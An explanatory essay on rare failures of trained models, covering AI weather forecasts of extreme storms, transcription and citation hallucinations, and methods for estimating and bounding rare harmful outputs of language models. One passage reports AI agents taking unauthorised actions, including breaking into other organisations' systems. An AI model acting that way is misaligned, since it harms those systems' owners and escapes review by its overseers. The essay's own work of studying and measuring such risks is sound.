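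Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a single day in 2023. Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts of the storm for each version of the training data, starting each of the five networks from 51 slightly different conditions. With strong storms in the training data, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5. Without them, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

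The networks were trained from different random weights, yet they agreed closely, and all of them were wrong in the dangerous direction. This is a problem for the idea that developers can detect missing knowledge by comparing the answers of several such networks. Nothing in the forecasts indicated that the storm was outside the range of the training data.

The usual measures of quality did not reveal the weakness either. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Strong cyclones are too rare to affect a global average much, just as a dam failure has little effect on average log loss.

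Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 test storms in that region they did about as well as the model trained on everything. They had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans. Cyclones outside the tropics did not help in the same way, even though their central pressure is often just as low. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physical processes that drive the two kinds of storm. If they are right, a network needs an example with similar dynamics, but that example can come from another region.

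Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of event. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they call the wider implications speculative.

### A dispute about record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several AI models without retraining them. They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at some place broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately.

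Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if something limited how far their forecasts could exceed it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exception from elsewhere, the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which the AI model GraphCast predicted well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

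Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison is unfair. The AI models were deterministic and trained on squared error, so they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as real weather. Evaluating forecasts only when a record was broken favours higher forecasts, and on those occasions HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) more than 80 percent of the time.

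Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison using only cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, and HRES still did better, though far fewer cases qualified. They also raised or lowered all the forecasts by multiples of their typical variation, which should partly correct for underestimated extremes. HRES still detected more records at the same proportion of correct warnings. The choice of target alone does not easily explain either result.

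Wessel and colleagues instead compared two probabilistic AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI models. Both AI models were also well calibrated for records, forecasting only slightly more of them than occurred.

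This is good evidence against the claim that AI models must do worse than physics-based models on record heat, but weaker evidence that they can predict events unlike any in their training data. Each record is specific to a place, a month and an hour of the day, so a record for London in July might be normal for Madrid. The old record is the highest of about 1,200 values (31 days in each of 39 Julys). In a stable climate, about one new value in 1,200 would beat it, and warming makes this more frequent. The calibration result therefore concerns events hundreds of times more common than one in a million. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

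The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting conditions of HRES, but only 317,268 were records in both. The AI models' advantage was inconsistent when measured against ERA5. They were again ahead when compared with weather station data, but about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles.

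One of their comparisons shows that forecasts can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated at extremes. They corrected the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical method that fits a Gaussian to past forecasts. The corrected forecasts looked well calibrated overall, on some measures better than the AI models' forecasts, yet they predicted about 39 percent more heat records than occurred. The error was on the cautious side in this case, but a check of overall calibration would not have revealed its size or direction.

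*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But it underestimated peak winds, and its ensembles had persistent calibration errors. The physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference winds. A town using FGN to decide whether to evacuate would benefit from the better track forecast but might still prepare for too weak a storm.

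### Separating the objective from the data

These experiments do not establish that maximum likelihood caused the failures. Sun and colleagues changed the training data and kept the objective and architecture the same. Their result shows that the missing storms mattered, but a model trained with a different objective on the same data might have failed too. A physics-based model can do better because its equations contain information that the weather record lacks, so its success doesn't show that the objective was at fault either.

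The dispute over heat records suggests that the training objective accounts for some of the reported weakness, since a forecast of the mean will understate extremes even when the model has learned a great deal about them. But the probabilistic models differ from the deterministic ones in other ways, including their architecture and fine-tuning data.

The cyclone results point more towards the training data as the cause. FGN and GenCast, another of the models, were trained with different objectives but underestimated peak winds by similar amounts. Their storms were similar in strength to those in ERA5, which both trained on and which also understates the strongest winds. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this similarity does not prove that the training data caused the bias. They propose comparing training objectives while keeping the architecture and computing budget the same. Sun and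 colleagues trained on data without the strongest storms, but with only one objective. Running the proposed comparison on such data would show how much of the failure a better objective could prevent.

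## When errors average out in use and when they do not

A weather model that underestimates the strongest storms can still be useful to a farmer deciding whether to cut hay tomorrow. A wrong probability does harm only if it leads to a worse decision, and the amount of harm depends on the stakes.

### Two decisions with the same benefit

Suppose a town council uses speech-recognition software to draft the minutes of its meetings. Each draft saves $10 of a clerk's time, and a serious error costs $50 to fix. The council thinks that 1 percent of drafts contain such an error, but the true figure is 2 percent. The council gains an average of $9 per meeting instead of the $9.50 it expected, so it is still right to use the software.

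Now suppose other software controls the gate of the town's dam. One adjustment saves $10 of electricity but could cause a flood costing $100 million. The software puts the probability of a flood at one in a billion, but the true figure is one in a million. The expected cost of flooding is 10 cents on the software's forecast but is actually $100, so each adjustment loses $90 on average.

| | Drafting minutes | Adjusting the gate |
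|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of a failure | $50 | $100 million |
| Expected cost according to the forecast | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| True expected cost | $1 | $100 |
| Highest acceptable probability of failure | 20% | 1 in 10 million |

The last row is the benefit divided by the cost of a failure. Both forecasts are well below it. The true probability could be 20 times the forecast for the minutes, and 100 times the forecast for the gate, before the decision became wrong. The gate decision therefore tolerates a larger relative error, but a forecast for a rare event can easily be wrong by more than a factor of 100. If the error rate for the minutes were 20 times the forecast, one draft in five would contain a serious error and the clerk would soon complain. But a flood forecast can be a thousand times too low for years before anyone has evidence against it.

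Log loss roughly tracks absolute errors, so it penalizes the less serious of these two mistakes more heavily. The harmless mistake about the minutes adds 0.0039 nats to the expected loss, about 660 times as much as the mistake about the gate.

### Repetition

The council can learn the true error rate for its minutes from experience. After 1,000 drafts, it would have expected 10 serious errors and found about 20. If the true rate were 1 percent, 20 or more errors would occur only about 0.3 percent of the time, so the council would have good reason to revise its forecast. The ten unexpected errors would have cost $500. Over a million drafts, in many towns, the number of errors would almost certainly be within a few percent of 20,000, and the average cost per draft would be very close to $1.

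Experience with the gate is misleading for much longer. After 1,000 adjustments there is a 99.9 percent chance that no flood has happened, and the council has saved $10 every time. But over a million adjustments, as with the million daily dam records earlier, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. The software's forecast implies a chance of only 0.1 percent. If the software adjusts the gate every 30 seconds, it will make a million adjustments in less than a year, and the council will probably discover the mistake when the town floods.

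With enough dams, the average result would settle at a loss of $90 per adjustment, so spreading the risk over many towns would not make the adjustments worthwhile. The calculation assumes that floods are independent, but copies of the same software share the same errors. A storm that one copy misjudges could therefore flood many towns on the same day.

### When one failure cannot be undone

A calculation in dollars assumes that later savings can make up for a flood, which is untrue if the flood kills people. Assigning such harm an infinite dollar cost would rule out every action with any chance of causing it, probably including leaving the gate alone.

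Standard theory about learning from a sequence of decisions adds up a learner's rewards over all steps and compares the total with that of the best available strategy. The difference is called regret, and a learner succeeds if its average regret per step tends to zero. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that this standard permits any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average shrinks. They instead study the probability of getting through the whole sequence without irreparable harm, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step, given that it has not happened already.

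Suppose a perfect supervisor would never cause a catastrophe, while a learner's chance of causing one is one in two on day 2, one in three on day 3, and so on. The learner's average daily risk over the first 1,000 days is about 0.65 percent, and this average approaches zero as the period gets longer, which meets the usual standard. But the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all 1,000 days is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1000, or one in 1,000.

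Plaut and colleagues require more of a learner that can put questions to a human mentor. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe must approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows. They prove that this is impossible in general unless the learner keeps asking at a steady rate. In the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Asking less and less often can be enough if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the mentor. If the town's engineers don't know about a weak layer in the dam, software that learns from them may do no better than they would.

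### Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

The AI researcher Paul Christiano used a similar distinction to divide up the problem of alignment, or making AI systems do what people want. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the system may perform badly for a while. But developers don't have to foresee every difficult situation, because they keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces, and it adapts before anything irreversible happens.

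Christiano also gives a formal version of this goal. The system's total result should fall short of a well-aligned system's by at most a constant multiple of

ρk√T

where ρ is the most that a single decision can matter, k is the delay (counted in decisions) before new data affect the system, and T is the total number of decisions. The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate.

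Suppose the constant is 1 and retraining takes effect at the next decision. For the minutes, ρ is about $50, so the average shortfall drops below the $10 benefit after about 25 drafts. For the gate, ρ is about $100 million, so reducing the average shortfall to $10 takes about 100 trillion adjustments. Retraining therefore works well for errors in the minutes but is almost useless for the gate.

The bound is proven only for convex losses, which have no false low points where training could get stuck. Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly. He also assumes an objective that scores decisions correctly, so retraining wouldn't fix errors that nobody recognises. Low stakes don't guarantee safety. He describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and things still go badly wrong because people can't understand the individual steps.

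The other part of the problem is handling catastrophes. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that people would not accept "even a single time", such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He wrote that ordinary machine learning typically can't avoid such events reliably without strong statistical assumptions. He proposed searching for situations in which the system would act catastrophically, before it meets them in the world, and training it on those failures. A complete search would take far too long, so a second AI system would look for likely failures. He thought this method, known as adversarial training, had serious problems and would not be enough on its own.

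Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) adopted both the method and the distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They described the aim as good average performance when no single action is catastrophic, and as avoiding worst-case failures when one could be. Ziegler credited the distinction to Christiano in an interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022).

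Maximum likelihood suits low-stakes uses fairly well, because training minimizes an average loss and the user also cares about average performance. The same model can be low-stakes in one job and high-stakes in another, so a developer can't determine the stakes by examining the model alone.

### Invented passages in speech transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, is a useful case because it learned by supervised maximum likelihood, without the reinforcement learning that complicates the study of chatbots. It learned to predict each token of a transcript from the recording and the preceding tokens. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio.

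In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than a human transcript. Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. In one, the speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper's transcript added that he had killed a number of people.

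The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and 38 percent of these contained material that the researchers classed as harmful. The largest category was violent, sexual or stereotyping content, at 19 percent. Other transcripts included made-up names, relationships or health conditions, or phrases typical of video presenters, such as "thanks for watching". The recordings were research data, so the study can't show how often invented text in a medical note or court record harms someone.

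Whisper invented text for 1.7 percent of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the others. The most likely reason is silence, which made up 41 percent of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15 percent of the rest. Rates are far higher on audio with no speech. An earlier test cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9 percent for the same version on their own test set and reduced it to 27.3 percent by adjusting the network's internal activity. A hospital that relied on the overall figure of about 1 percent could badly underestimate the rate for patients who pause often.

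Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, can hide the problem because it counts wrong words regardless of what they mean. Koenecke and colleagues note that a reader can easily tell that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence may permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from five other companies produced none. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the original Whisper, because the researchers had selected recordings on which it failed. In a random sample of 250 recordings, the updated version invented text for one that had previously produced none. The original count is probably too low, since the search missed any invention that was identical in both runs. The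 researchers suspect that Whisper relies more on generative language modelling than its rivals do. If so, the inventions depend on its design as well as its training objective.

### Invented citations in courts and journals

The best-known record of hallucinations in use is a database of court cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin found 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

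The recent figures may still rise. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025. So Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older cases after the year ended.

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants have written with AI. Charlotin also tracks court decisions rather than all false citations, and he includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, where researchers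 can't easily find them. Lee (2026) warns that the entries in a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, mix confirmed, suspected and disputed errors. People without lawyers account for 64 percent of the entries, but Lee says this does not show that they make such errors more often than lawyers do.

Unlike Charlotin's count, tests of legal software can give an error rate, because the number of answers tested is known. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in research tools that look up documents before answering. These rates don't measure how many errors reach a judge, as Charlotin's count does. A tool can invent something in a quarter of its test answers and still add nothing to that count if lawyers check every answer.

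Researchers can study scientific references more systematically, because the papers are public and a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references fail to match any known work for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors, so they counted only the increase since late 2022, before language models came into wide use. Their estimates for August 2025 were:

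| Archive | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The number of fabricated references can be uncertain even when the total number of references is known. A separate audit of PubMed Central, described in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, flagged 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in papers published over more than three years. That is about half the number Zhao and colleagues estimate for one month. The audit flagged individual references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess over a baseline, so the two methods can give very different totals.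 Both found a steep rise from mid-2024.

The newest models may invent far fewer references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which recent models almost never cited nonexistent sources. But older models are still in use, and the references they have already invented stay in the literature until someone removes them.

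### Unauthorised actions and human review

In 2026, AI developers also reported that agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, had taken unauthorised actions. Some agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are closer to the high-stakes case than a false citation is, because an intrusion can do damage before anyone can review it.

Public reports of incidents involving AI agents are weak evidence about maximum likelihood. Developers also train these agents by reinforcement learning, so we cannot attribute their conduct to maximum likelihood alone. The reports also depend on what developers notice and disclose, and they do not show how many runs ended without an incident.

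Many people who study or use these systems consider their errors manageable because a person can check and correct the output. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, argues that lawyers can catch many mistakes by looking up the cases. *Calm-Whisper* also says that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the text Whisper invents when someone is speaking.

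Even errors that reach a court are often correctable. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana judge who found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

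This view seems right for most drafting, searching and transcription, where a failure resembles an error in the council's minutes, but it assumes that someone checks the output. The lawyer in Louisiana knew that his first draft contained false quotations, asked Claude to fix them, and didn't read the result. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references pass arXiv's moderation, which doesn't set out to check reference lists. When preprints later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent of their invented references remained. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers in the PubMed Central audit. Fabricated references were also more common in review articles, on which doctors often base clinical guidelines, so an error that does little harm in one paper could eventually affect treatment.

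At the dam, review would have to come before each adjustment. An engineer who stopped 999 of every 1,000 dangerous adjustments would bring the true risk down to the one in a billion that the software forecast. But no engineer can examine an adjustment every 30 seconds, so the council would probably have the software refer only the risky ones. If the software chose them by its own forecasts, it would never refer the adjustments it wrongly rated as safe.

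## How far testing can bound a rare failure

Testing a finished model can put an upper limit on the probability of a rare failure, at a stated level of confidence, even if the training method gives no such limit. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

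p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it is why 300 days without an unannounced flood supported a limit of one in 100. A limit of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion requires three billion. If engineers tested the dam's software on the real gate, with an adjustment every 30 seconds, the first test would last almost three years and the second almost 3,000 years.

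A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is exactly one in a million, three million trials will produce no failures only 5 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the software would need a true rate of about one in 58 million. The council could agree in advance to tolerate one failure, but the limit would then be about 4.7/n, so the test would need 4.7 million trials.

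A clean record is also weak evidence about a much longer future. Suppose an engineer starts by considering every failure probability from zero to one equally likely. After n clean trials, she should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, to the next n trials all being clean.

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use, that testers recognise every failure, and that the system stays the same. If a developer finds a failure and retrains the model, the result is a new system, so the count of failure-free tests starts again from zero.

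### Aircraft, cars and chatbots

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied similar arithmetic to software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. For such systems, the acceptable probability of failure during a mission of one to ten hours was only about one in ten million to one in a billion. At one in a billion over ten hours, the average time to a failure is ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought developers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

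Another approach is to extrapolate a program's failure rate from the bugs that programmers find and fix. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the same trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

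Littlewood and Strigini reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in 1993 about software that needs ultra-high dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability, although the standard highly recommends such testing for the most safety-critical software.

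Kalra and Paddock made the corresponding argument about self-driving cars in 2016. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. A software update during that time would make the earlier miles weaker evidence.

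Chatbots are easier to test, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and does not have to wait for users. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving only one input a day could be tested to their standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But someone must decide whether each output was a failure. A person who read one reply a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read three million replies.

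Developers therefore use another model as the judge. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, no number of tests can limit the probability of that harm.

Another way to avoid long tests is to combine several systems and multiply their failure probabilities. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, two or more of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that programmers often make the same mistakes. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Even a long test can miss rare shared failures. If independence implied one joint failure in ten billion hours, but the true rate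 was one in ten million, a century of testing would show no joint failure about 92 percent of the time.

A developer who uses one language model to check another faces the same difficulty, especially if the two models learned from similar data. The five weather networks that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong storms all erred in the same direction on Hurricane Lee.

### Sampling from a less safe model

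Several recent methods estimate small probabilities with far fewer samples. But an estimate may be too low about as often as it is too high, whereas a 95 percent upper limit must be too low at most 5 percent of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five openly available chat models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. They recorded each model's reply when it always chose the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 replies to each request at random. A judge model decided which replies were harmful.

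| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity so that it produced harmful replies more often, drew replies from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) equal 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. With k replies x₁ to xₖ from the altered model,

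estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum over i of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The altered model produces each reply q/p times as often as the original, and the weight p/q cancels this factor. The average over many repetitions equals the true probability, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply the original can.

Suppose the town runs a chatbot that has one harmful reply, which it gives with a probability of one in 10,000. An altered version gives that reply 20 percent of the time. Among 500 replies from the altered version, about 100 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct answer, one in 10,000. The typical error is about 9 percent. A sample of 500 replies from the original chatbot would contain no harmful reply 95 percent of the time, and matching the 9 percent error would take about 1.25 million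 replies.

Now suppose the chatbot also has a second harmful reply, with a probability of one in 1,000, which the altered version gives only once in 100,000 times. The true risk is 11 in 10,000. But 500 replies from the altered version will include the second kind only 0.5 percent of the time. In the other 99.5 percent of cases the estimate stays near one in 10,000, eleven times too low, and the calculated error is still about 9 percent. (The method remains unbiased because, in the rare case where the second reply appears, its weight of 100 makes the estimate enormous.)

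The developer could protect against this by drawing half of the 500 replies from the original chatbot. If all 250 were clean, the rule of three would rule out a kind of harm that the altered model misses only if its probability were above 1.2 percent. Importance sampling can therefore give a good estimate of the harms that the altered model tends to produce, but the guarantee for harms it tends to miss comes from the original chatbot's replies.

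The estimates agreed well with direct sampling. Angell and colleagues found that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, and that their method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. When the true probability is one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 replies has a 37 percent chance of containing no harmful ones, and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found none. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion for a request to Phi-4, and 10,000 samples are too few to check them.

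Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from below one in a million to 19 percent for the riskiest rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful replies. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk to users who phrase the request differently.

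The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside auditors usually can't apply it to commercial models. Angell and colleagues also warn that judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that judges don't detect.

### Approaching a failure in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only a model's replies. It studies two failures that waste computing power: replies of 20,000 tokens or more, and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly.

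The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest replies. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the new reply is still above the cutoff for the longest tenth. The rules for proposing changes preserve the original relative probabilities of the prompts above the cutoff. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts, and the process repeats. Since each round keeps a tenth of the previous set, the overall probability is 0.1 raised to the number of completed rounds, times the share of the final set that reaches the target.

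For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, based on 3,700 evaluations. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one reply that long.

This works because reply length varies by degree, so the search can move from long replies to longer ones. But a flood caused by one wrong command to a gate may have no milder versions to guide the search. A developer would need a severity score that rises before the failure occurs, and finding one may require knowing how the failure happens.

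The prompts are also very unlike users' questions. The procedure fills 40 positions with randomly chosen tokens, using a numerical map of a model's vocabulary. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B gave over-long replies to 55 percent of prompts when the map was its own, and to 0.9 percent when the map came from a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures allow comparisons between models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often a failure happens in deployment. They compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within direct sampling's 95 percent interval each time. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

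### Estimating from a model's internal activity

Importance sampling and step-by-step search both have to produce the failure at least once, which may be impossible even when its probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of how often each one appears.

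In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out this problem for language models and tested estimation methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of Python code or English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies and selected tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

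Two of their methods used forms of importance sampling to search for inputs likely to produce the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, used the network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. The method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real activations yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

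Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates using only the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, so unlike log loss, this measure makes understating a rare risk the worse error.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero, for which the measure used in the comparison is undefined. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities for a deployed model.

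Parulekar and Liu introduced an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more an underestimate counts than an overestimate. They also applied a version of step-by-step search to the network's activations instead of its inputs. Their method beat the older Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model when the two kinds of error counted about equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. That tendency makes it attractive for a cautious audit, but an estimate that is usually too high is not an upper limit unless someone proves how often it can fall short.

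These experiments differ greatly from the failures that worry safety researchers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous single token, and that serious harm would more likely involve long outputs or a series of actions. They also drew the tokens in each input independently, whereas the tokens in ordinary text depend on one another.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

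A deployed model receives many more queries than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the risk of the worst query at deployment from the riskiest queries in a small test. They first measured, for each test query, the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single reply, because queries with probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion will usually both get a harmless answer.

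The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score −ln(−ln p). Under this assumption, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They estimate the factor by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

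Suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Continuing that trend gives the last two rows of this table.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Probability of harm from that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
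| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

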